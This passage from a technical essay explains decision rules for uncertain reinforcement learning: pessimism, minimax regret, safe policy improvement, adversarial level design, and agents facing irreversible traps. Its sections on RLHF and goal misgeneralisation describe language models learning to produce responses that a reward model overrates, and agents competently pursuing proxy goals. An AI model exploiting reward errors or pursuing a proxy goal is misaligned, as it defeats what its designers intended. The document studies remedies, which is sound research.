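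Suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 10,000 times in the records, while ten other actions are worth 0 and appear once each. At least one of the ten will look better than the good action about 82% of the time. The agent then picks a worthless action and expects to gain more than 1 from it. An agent that could experiment would soon discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't.

Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate depend on the same data. The problem gets worse when the agent makes several decisions in a row, because the estimated value of an early action includes the highest estimates for later steps. Overestimates late in a plan therefore make its early actions look better too.

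### Lower confidence bounds

The usual remedy is to subtract a margin from each estimate, with a larger margin for actions that have fewer records, and choose the action with the highest result. This result is called a lower confidence bound, and the true value probably exceeds it. If the margin in the example is two standard errors, the good action scores about 0.98, and a worthless action would need a recorded reward above 2.98 to beat it. The chance that at least one of the ten worthless actions does so is about 1.4%.

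For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step:

cautious value of an action = estimated (reward + cautious value of the next state) − margin

Agents that can experiment often add a margin of the same kind as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, but here the margin is subtracted.

An agent that learns only from recorded data can be cautious by applying maximin value to a set of hypotheses based on that data. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy whose lowest value under any statistically plausible model is highest. They warn that if the margins for uncertainty are too small, the agent still favours policies whose values were overestimated by chance, and if they are too large, it is too conservative to perform well.

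Subtracting a margin also gives a guarantee about regret. Suppose every action's true value lies within its margin of the estimate. The action the agent chooses is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the lower bound of the truly best action. That in turn is at most two margins below the best action's true value. Therefore

regret ≤ 2 × (the margin of the best action)

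The margins of the other actions don't affect this bound. For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the total margin along the path the best policy would take. The agent can therefore do well with records full of bad decisions, as long as they also contain enough good ones. The theorem assumes that the margins are valid and that the records come from the same world the agent will act in, but the records don't have to cover every situation and action.

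### A well-tested option and a barely tested one

Suppose the records show that one option is worth between 0.39 and 0.41, while another, which people have rarely tried, could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Barely tested | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

An agent that uses maximin value picks the well-tested option, while one that uses minimax regret picks the barely tested option, because it could miss out on up to 0.61 by avoiding that option but can lose at most 0.41 by taking it. If the minimax-regret agent can randomise, it takes the barely tested option with a probability of about 0.6, which lowers its largest possible regret to about 0.25.

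The widths of the ranges have no influence on the minimax regret choice between two options. Let the ranges be m₁ ± w₁ and m₂ ± w₂, and suppose either value can occur together with any other. The largest regrets are then

option 1: (m₂ − m₁) + w₁ + w₂

option 2: (m₁ − m₂) + w₁ + w₂

Both widths appear in both lines, so the agent chooses the option with the higher midpoint. It prefers a barely tested option with a midpoint of 0.5 to a thoroughly tested one with a midpoint of 0.4, as would an agent that ignored its uncertainty. This seems a serious weakness in a rule meant to make agents cautious about what they don't know. If the agent can randomise, wide ranges bring its choice closer to a coin toss, but it still doesn't matter which option has the wide range.

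Adding more options changes this. If there are two barely tested options, each worth between 0 and 1, choosing either has a largest regret of 1, because it could be worth 0 while the other is worth 1. The well-tested option still has a largest regret of 0.61, so an agent that can't randomise now chooses it. An agent that can randomise tosses a coin between the two barely tested options, which has a largest regret of 0.5. With three barely tested options, both agents choose the well-tested one. So minimax regret can agree with pessimism when there are many unfamiliar options, but for a different reason, which is that an agent picking one of them is likely to miss the best one.

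### Does regret justify pessimism?

The example takes the ranges as given. Wald and Savage asked the question one stage earlier, before the data arrive, by judging a rule on its average results over all the data it might receive. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, do this for a single choice between several options. They study rules that score each option by

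average recorded reward + α / √(number of records)

and choose the highest score. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it neutral, and a positive α makes it optimistic, so that it favours options with few records.

They prove that all three kinds are minimax optimal in regret, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. The worst case depends mainly on the option with the fewest records. No rule can reliably determine whether that option is slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, and a moderate α doesn't add much to the resulting error. The theorem doesn't rule out differences like the one in the example above, where pessimism had a largest regret of 0.61 instead of 0.41.

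No rule is best in every environment. If the records cover a good option thoroughly, the pessimistic rule finds it, while the optimistic rule may choose a bad option that nobody has tried. But the pessimistic rule chooses a bad option when the records cover only bad ones, which the optimistic rule avoids. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule with a good worst case, there is an environment where its regret is many times that of another such rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

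This evidence still gives pessimism some support. If the records cover a random half of ten options well, the pessimistic rule has a better regret bound than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 99.6%. The optimistic rule can have the better bound only if the records cover every bad option well and no good one, which rarely happens when there are many options. With two options, the rules are equally likely to do better, and simulations by Xiao and colleagues showed the same pattern.

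Justifying pessimism more generally requires a different criterion. One such criterion divides the regret in each environment by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value there when it is already known which option is best. By this measure, the pessimistic rule is close to optimal, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

A rough calculation shows how much the weighting matters. The uncertainty is ±0.5 for the barely tested option and ±0.01 for the well-tested one. Choosing the well-tested option has a regret of up to 0.61 when the other is better, and dividing that by the better option's uncertainty, 0.5, gives about 1.2. Choosing the barely tested option has a regret of up to 0.41 when the well-tested one is better, and dividing that by 0.01 gives 41. The weighted criterion therefore picks the well-tested option by a wide margin.

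Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs. This is not a contradiction, because their proof divides the regret by the uncertainty along the best policy's path and so uses a similar weighting. Both papers show that a pessimistic agent does well when the records cover the best policy, but not that a designer should care mostly about those cases. A designer who thinks that the people in the records usually knew what they were doing has a good reason to, because good actions will then tend to be well recorded.

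Tests of offline methods tend to rely on the same assumption. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that the promising results almost always come from data recorded by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, a setup it calls unrealistic. Such data favours pessimistic methods.

The same paper proves that no method can make up for records that leave out too much. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions 20 times in a row, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A data-collecting policy that chooses at random will find that sequence about once in a million attempts. The paper shows that in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even with the best data-collecting policy fixed in advance.

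### Measuring the gain over a baseline

A hospital that considers replacing its doctors' habits with a learned policy may care less about the lowest possible value than about whether patients will do worse than they do now. Safe policy improvement is the problem of finding a policy that is guaranteed to be at least as good as the baseline. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, solve it with baseline-relative pessimism:

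maximise over π: the minimum over θ of [ V(π,θ) − V(baseline,θ) ]

Copying the baseline always scores zero, so the best policy can't score below zero. If the true model is in the hypothesis set, the agent therefore does at least as well as the baseline in the real world. The term "baseline regret" means the same here as in the earlier work on learning from demonstrations.

An older test accepts a new policy only if its lowest value is above the baseline's highest value. This is much too strict, because the two values may come from different hypotheses. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, the new policy makes a known improvement of 1 at the first step. Both policies then reach the same uncertain step, which is worth either 10 or −10. The new policy is therefore worth 11 or −9 in total, and the baseline 10 or −10. The older test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy. Even the baseline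 would fail the test against itself. Baseline-relative pessimism accepts the new policy because it is better by exactly 1 under either hypothesis.

Plain maximin value would also accept it, since −9 is better than −10. The two rules disagree in a second example:

| Policy | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 | Gain under model 1 | Gain under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
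| First action | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Either, with equal chances | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them at random guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. Under maximin value, the agent always takes the second action, because its lowest value is 2. Minimax regret gives the same mixture as baseline-relative pessimism, because the best achievable values, 3 and 2, are each 1 above the baseline's.

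Judging both policies under the same model makes the calculation harder. Petrik and colleagues prove that just finding the worst-case gain of one given policy is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty is independent between states. The adversary has to find a single model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and it can no longer treat each state separately.

The problem becomes easy again if the agent knows exactly what happens when it follows the baseline, because the baseline's value is then the same under every hypothesis and the rule reduces to maximin value. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation by treating the model as error-free for the baseline's actions, which is reasonable when the records come from people following the baseline. The agent then departs from the baseline in states where the data are good and follows it elsewhere.

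The approximation was tested on two problems: a small grid that represents customers using a website, and using a battery to trade electricity at changing prices. With little data, it improved on the baseline much more than the older test did on the grid, and it gave the best results in most of the battery runs. An agent that trusted its estimated model could perform much worse than the baseline. The battery results are promising but preliminary, because they average only five runs.

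### An actor and a critic

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Their method, ATAC, trains two networks against each other. The actor is the policy. The critic is a function f that estimates how valuable each action is in each state, and it plays the part of the hypothesis θ. For whatever policy the actor proposes, training adjusts the critic to minimise

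(average of f for the actor's actions − average of f for the recorded actions) + β × (how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions)

The first part is the actor's estimated gain over the behaviour policy. The critic therefore searches for a way of valuing actions that rates the actor below the behaviour policy while still fitting the data reasonably well. The actor then chooses the policy with the highest estimated gain. A small β lets the critic fit the data less closely, which makes the method more pessimistic.

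Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the actor never does worse than the behaviour policy, whatever the value of β. The true value function fits the records perfectly, so it makes the second part of the critic's total zero. The critic minimises that total and could always choose the true value function, so the total is never higher than the actor's true gain, apart from a constant factor. The second part can't be negative, so the estimated gain isn't higher than the true gain either. If the actor copies the behaviour policy, its estimated gain is zero under any f. The actor's best policy must therefore have an estimated gain of at least zero, so its true gain is at least zero too.

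When records are limited, the guarantee weakens as β grows. It also requires a critic network that can represent the true value function and an actor network that can represent the behaviour policy.

Absolute pessimism, which takes the worst case of the policy's own value, lacks this protection. When β is zero, its critic can assign any policy a low value, so the actor learns nothing, whereas ATAC learns to imitate the behaviour policy. A designer using ATAC can therefore start with β at zero and raise it gradually without performance falling below that of the behaviour policy. In one test, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only within a narrow range.

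Cheng and colleagues ran both versions on 24 datasets from D4RL, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which an expert scores about 100. At the end of training, ATAC scored higher on 17, absolute pessimism scored higher on five, and they tied on two. The table shows some of the results.

| Records | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium and expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
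| Running robot, medium and expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopping robot, medium data | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Robot hand opening a door, expert data | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

In the first two rows, absolute pessimism did worse than the policy that produced the data, which is what a guarantee relative to the baseline is meant to prevent. However, these results aren't purely offline, because Cheng and colleagues chose β for each set of records and each version by testing the trained policies in the simulator.

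The guarantee failed in the last row, where ATAC did worse than the behaviour policy on all eight sets of records that came from people, or partly from imitations of them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor's network couldn't represent what the people were doing. Ordinary imitation learning also did badly on those records. An agent can't fall back on a baseline it can't copy, and this may be a common problem when the baseline is human behaviour.

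### When the agent merely copies

Under baseline-relative pessimism, the agent departs from the baseline only if it can do better under every hypothesis. If the hypothesis set is finite and the agent may randomise, this is impossible exactly when some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses would make the baseline the best policy on average. The wider the hypothesis set, the easier it is to find such probabilities. If doctors always prescribe the same drug in the same circumstances, the records contain nothing about how any other drug would work in those circumstances, and the agent will keep prescribing the same one.

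An agent that copies the staff can also copy habits that look pointless. Suppose the staff take the well-tested option from the earlier example 99% of the time and the barely tested one 1%. An agent using pessimism on value always takes the well-tested option. An agent using baseline-relative pessimism still takes the barely tested option 1% of the time, because that option might be better, and dropping it could then make the agent slightly worse than the staff.

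Now suppose the staff always take the well-tested option, worth 0.39 to 0.41, and the alternative is worth between 0.38 and 1. Both kinds of pessimistic agent stay with the tested option because the alternative could be slightly worse. This is too cautious if most of the hypotheses put the alternative well above 0.41. A minimax-regret agent switches, because its largest possible regret is 0.03 if it switches and 0.61 if it stays. If the alternative is better, the pessimistic agents will never find out, because they add no new records about it.

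### Fine-tuning language models

A language model trained against a learned reward model faces much the same problem as an offline agent. The reward model is trained on human comparisons of only a limited set of responses. As training moves the language model towards responses unlike those, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

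Most of the recent remedies are forms of pessimism. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) goes further and proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over scores, from which developers can derive one corrected reward for ordinary training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains with a reward model that estimates its own reliability, and weights its scores accordingly. This reduced the exploitation of the reward model's errors on three sets of preference data.

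As in Inverse Reward Design, a worst case over uncertain reward weights needs a reference point. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) usually uses the average features of responses from the model before RLHF. It penalizes a response more the further its features are from that average, and a response that matches the average gets no penalty. This is baseline-relative pessimism, with the earlier model as the baseline.

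*From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling. It trains a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly for unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from their scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the best number of samples, and then with 512 samples.

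| Method | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The small network had been trained only on school mathematics. On the other two tests, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. This is close to copying the baseline, and it suggests the reward model's scores did more harm than good there. The tests used a small language model and a weak reward model, so a better reward model might well give a different ranking.

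Other researchers have started to use regret. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses methods for choosing among sampled responses by how much true reward they lose compared with the best policy, and looks for a middle course between optimism and pessimism. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go further and train a language model to minimise its largest regret. They allow the reward model's scores for the responses to one prompt to be wrong by a total of δ, in either direction. Suppose there are three possible responses, with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The two rules then give the responses these probabilities:

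| Total error δ | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 83%, 17%, 0% |
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

Under maximin value, the worst case is a lower score for the response the agent gives most often. The agent does best by spreading probability evenly over the top few responses, as a quantilizer does, ignoring the differences in their scores. Under minimax regret, the worst case is a higher score for a high-scoring response that the agent seldom gives. The agent therefore gives such responses some probability but still favours those with higher scores. This difference is why Wang and colleagues consider maximin value over-pessimistic.

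Calculating the largest regret exactly would mean considering every possible response, so the training method estimates it from samples. In practice, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the model rarely gives, whereas pessimistic methods penalize unusual ones. The bonus can grow as the model moves away from its starting point, since the reward model is probably less reliable there.

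A separate "gold" reward model, not used in training, scored the results. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods, GRPO and PPO, and only 0.79 for training for the worst-case value. This is the best evidence so far that regret can be the better rule for fine-tuning, at least for the average quality of responses. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a very harmful but very rare response would hardly change an average score. A high score on a response that the model seldom gives may also be a mistake by the reward model, and the bonus makes the model more likely to give that response.

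## Which rule should choose the situations an agent trains on?

When an agent trains in a simulator, its designers can create new situations for it to practise in, so it isn't limited to a fixed record. They still have to decide which situations to create. A warehouse robot might meet boxes in any arrangement, and nobody can list all the arrangements that matter. In unsupervised environment design, the designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings. Each complete setting is called a level and serves as a hypothesis θ.

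*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced this framework and matched ways of choosing levels to the classical decision rules. Choosing levels at random corresponds to equal weights. An adversary that chooses the levels where the agent scores lowest corresponds to maximin value, and one that chooses those where the agent's regret is largest corresponds to minimax regret.

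The first kind of adversary can easily succeed by walling off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing. This level determines the worst case, just as the hopeless hypothesis did for the server agent. But an unsolvable level has no regret, because the best policy scores zero on it too. An adversary that maximises regret therefore has to find levels that some policy could solve but the agent doesn't.

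### Two agents and an adversary

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which nobody knows in advance. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The adversary builds a level, and both the agent in training (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist) attempt it several times. The estimate is

regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return)

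Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it. If neither the antagonist nor the protagonist can solve the level, both score zero and the adversary gains nothing.

The adversary also earns more by starting with easy levels. In the maze task, reaching the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9·M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.96 in a maze it solves in 10 steps and 0.64 in one it solves in 100. If the protagonist would fail both mazes, the adversary gains more from the shorter one. Once the protagonist has learned to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

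Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows minimax regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do as well as they can against it. If those two don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

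PAIRED can also get stuck on unsolvable levels if the adversary rarely builds solvable ones at the start, because the adversary then gets no signal about how to improve. In one version, the adversary filled in the maze square by square, and the agents learned to solve paths averaging only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version that worked. Dennis and colleagues suspect that most of the early mazes were impossible.

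### When does minimax regret ensure success?

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. Rewards may vary among successes and among failures, but each range must be narrower than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

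Suppose successes are worth 75 to 100 and failures −1 to 0. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 25 on those levels and at most 1 on unsolvable ones. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there, so it can't minimize maximum regret.

Two examples show that the other rules lack this property. The first has two levels, one of which is unsolvable. The second has five levels and five risky policies, each of which fails on a different level.

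| Example | Policy | Lowest value | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 on both levels | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First | 100 on one level, −1 on the other | −1 | 49.5 | 1 |
| Second | 75 on every level | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Second | 100 on four levels, 0 on one | 0 | 80 | 100 |

In the first example, maximin value selects the policy that always fails, because that avoids losing 1 on a level that nobody can solve. In the second, an agent that maximises its average picks a risky policy, even though another policy always succeeds. Changing the probabilities of the levels doesn't help, because at least one of the five risky policies will always average 80 or more.

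The theorem doesn't cover agents that randomise. In the second example, an agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random averages 80 on every level, so its largest expected regret is 20. This is lower than the 25 for the policy that always succeeds, but the agent fails one time in five. Most reinforcement learning agents randomise during training, so a low expected regret doesn't by itself mean that an agent reliably succeeds.

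Dennis and colleagues tested the three approaches on mazes that the agents had not seen. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a maximin adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. In a second test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the maximin adversary could push as hard as the robot could, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it performed better with unfamiliar weights and friction. PAIRED agents still failed most labyrinth attempts, so they aren't reliable, but the results support the argument about unsolvable levels.

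### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new situation by competently pursuing something its designers didn't want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" does about as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese". When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still finds its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

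"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal. A level is revealing if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal can fall more than some amount C short of the best return for the true goal. On every other level in the theorems, any policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training is imperfect and stops at a policy within ε of the optimum.

The first theorem concerns agents that maximise their average return in training. If the share of revealing levels in training is at most ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly on every level still counts as nearly optimal there, because it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing one. If a share β of the deployment levels is revealing, the same policy falls more than βC short of the best average return in deployment. For example, with ε and the training share both at 1%,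 β at 90% and C at 0.5, the policy loses an average of at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

The second theorem is that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return in deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. It requires that the agent can see which level it is in and that the adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment. An agent that sees the level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the best return on each level, including the revealing ones.

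The comparison between the theorems is not quite fair, because the second assumes that training keeps the shortfall below ε on every level, which is much harder than keeping the average shortfall below ε. With perfect training, maximising the average would also work, as long as every level had some chance of appearing.

Maximin value permits goal misgeneralisation, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in an appendix. If the cheese is unreachable on one level, every policy's worst-case return is zero, so "go to the corner" is as good as any other policy. Even if all levels are solvable, if the best possible return on one of them is 0.2, the agent has no reason to earn more than 0.2 on any other. In their tests, about 80% of the maximin adversary's mazes were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents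 did badly even on those random mazes.

### How rare can the revealing levels be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels in the underlying supply from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They used two methods that keep a list of high-regret levels and train on those, instead of PAIRED. One of them, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the listed levels. For each method, they estimated regret either from the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level or from the true best return, which they found by solving the maze exactly.

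Agents trained on random levels kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels were revealing. With the regret methods, 1% was enough to prevent this, and some methods needed less. The adversaries had found the rare revealing levels and shown them to the agent far more often than random sampling would. In a second task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, random training needed only about 1%. Training on random levels for seven and a half times as long helped a little, but it still did worse than most of the regret methods when fewer levels were revealing.

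In the third task, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so the mouse learned to value them for their own sake. ACCEL did worse than random training here when it estimated regret from past returns. The agent seldom achieved a high return on a revealing level by chance, so the estimate didn't reflect that one was possible. With exact regret, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks at every share above zero.

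If the supply contained no revealing levels, the result depended on what the edits could change. When ACCEL could move only the walls and the mouse's starting point, it never produced a level with the cheese outside the corner. When it could move the cheese, it built its own revealing levels and the agent learned the right goal. But a designer who lets the algorithm move the cheese has already anticipated that it might be elsewhere, and the hard cases in practice are probably those nobody has anticipated.

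The results also depend on a correct reward signal in the revealing levels. This is a strong assumption, because designers are most likely to make mistakes about situations they rarely think about, as Alice did with lava in Inverse Reward Design. If the reward function mistakenly valued lava, a regret-maximising adversary would choose levels where the agent missed that reward, and training on them would teach the agent to walk on lava. Minimax regret can correct an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward function, but if the reward function itself is wrong, it could make the agent better at following it.

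### Why regret suits training

Minimax regret made the server agent take larger risks when someone added a gamble to its options. Using regret to choose training levels avoids that problem for two reasons. First, failures in a simulator do no harm. Second, the adversary uses regret to pick levels for the agent to learn from, so a level where the agent loses heavily is useful.

The other is that an agent that can see which level it is in doesn't have to trade one level against another. The server agent had to choose before knowing whether the undocumented program existed, so reducing its regret under one hypothesis raised it under the other. If it could find out first, it would choose Bold when the update was safe and Wait when it wasn't, and its regret would be zero under both. That policy also satisfies maximin value, but so does always waiting, so minimax regret is the more demanding rule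 here.

### When regret cannot be removed

The second reason no longer holds if the agent can't tell some levels apart. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and choosing the wrong end loses 1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 on both levels and more practice won't reduce it.

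The adversary may also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. An agent that fails all of these has a regret of at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes. The agent already satisfies minimax regret and may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. Much the same happens under maximin value when a level is unsolvable, except that the worst case there is a level with an unavoidably low return rather than unavoidable regret.

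Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to such cases, but the guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest achievable maximum regret over all levels and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the agent will meet only ordinary mazes, the first is 1 and the second is 0, so the guarantee weakens by 1. This makes it useless, because the best return is only 0.9.

Beukman and colleagues propose applying minimax regret repeatedly. The agent first learns a policy for the levels with the largest regret. It then keeps that behaviour in every situation that could arise on those levels, and changes what it does elsewhere to minimise its largest regret on the remaining levels. Repeating this never raises the original maximum regret, and it gives the agent a reason to learn the ordinary mazes.

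One test of the idea used a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent could see which lever was correct on visible levels but not on hidden ones, where the stakes were ten times as high. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while even the worst choice on a visible level has a regret of only 2. The ordinary regret method therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and it failed on visible ones. With the repeated method, the agent always chose correctly on visible levels and did no worse on hidden ones. In a walking task with similar hidden levels, a two-legged robot scored 344 with the repeated method and 126 with the ordinary one.

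Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they say it has seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires checking whether a given sequence of events could occur on a given set of levels, which would be difficult outside a toy environment. But hidden facts are common in the real world, and a server agent trained on realistic companies would often be unable to see which old programs those companies were running.

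### Better estimates of regret

The problem has seldom appeared, partly because most methods don't measure regret accurately. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that two common estimates of regret mostly failed to identify the levels an agent could still learn from. The estimates tracked how often the agent succeeded, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well where it could be calculated.

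Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Their method beat the earlier ones in four environments, including on each agent's own worst levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score.

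In *TRACED* (2025), Cho, Im and colleagues try to improve the regret estimate itself by adding a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next on a level. They also favour levels that seem to help agents learn others. After the same number of updates, their agents solved 22% more test mazes than ACCEL's, using 6% more computing time.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimate regret by looking for attempts that go worse than the agent expected. If the agent reaches a point from which it expects to earn 0.8 and then earns nothing, the level scores roughly 0.8. They tested this on mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to open a locked door. Random generation rarely produces such mazes, and one of the older estimates gives a level a high score only if the agent has already done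 well on it at least once. The new estimate clearly improved on the older ones, and learnability also did poorly. Building each maze as the agent explored it gave the best results, but training took about four times as long.

Some recent work moves further away from regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that high-regret levels may not be efficient to learn from, and *PACE* (2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters. These approaches may well teach an agent faster, but the theorem about goal misgeneralisation requires the maximum regret to be small, and selecting levels by learning progress doesn't ensure that.

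The difference matters most when an agent has thoroughly learned the wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so p and learnability are both zero on those levels, even though true regret is close to its maximum. Mead and colleagues likewise give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, because their estimate might otherwise favour unsolvable levels. PAIRED's second agent might find the cheese and expose the mistake, as long as it hasn't also learned to run to the corner.

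## What happens when the agent learns as it acts and some mistakes are permanent?

Unlike an agent in a simulator, an agent that learns on the job may not be able to start again after it fails. Some mistakes lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can never get back to doing well. For example, if the server agent erases the only copy of the company's data, nothing it does afterwards will restore the data.

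Researchers usually say an agent has learned its environment if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero the longer it runs. An agent can often achieve this when it can recover from its mistakes. For example, an agent choosing between two slot machines can try each a few hundred times, and its losses on the worse machine soon become negligible when averaged over all its plays.

With traps, no agent can guarantee this without help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns 1 at every step, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before it acts. If it starts with b with probability p, its average regret is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so its regret in at least one world is 1/2 or more, however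 long it runs. Maximin value and minimax regret agree here because the best achievable value is 1 in both worlds, and both rules choose each action with probability 1/2.

Most theories of learning assume that there are no traps or that someone regularly resets the agent. Others measure regret from wherever the agent currently is, so an agent in a trap counts as doing well because nothing it could do there would be better. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

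### A door and an adviser

Suppose an agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.4, or go through a door, for a reward of 1 if the room behind it is safe and 0 if it is a trap. Each reward covers the agent's whole future. The agent can also first ask someone who knows what is behind the door, which lowers its reward by 0.05, then enter if the room is safe and stay if it isn't.

| Option | Value if safe | Value if a trap | Lowest value | Largest regret |
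|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Enter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If there is nobody to ask, the maximin agent stays. The minimax regret agent enters or, if it can randomise, enters with probability 0.6, which lowers its largest expected regret to 0.24. Neither agent seems sensibly cautious, because the maximin agent never finds out what is behind the door and the minimax regret agent enters a possible trap more often than not.

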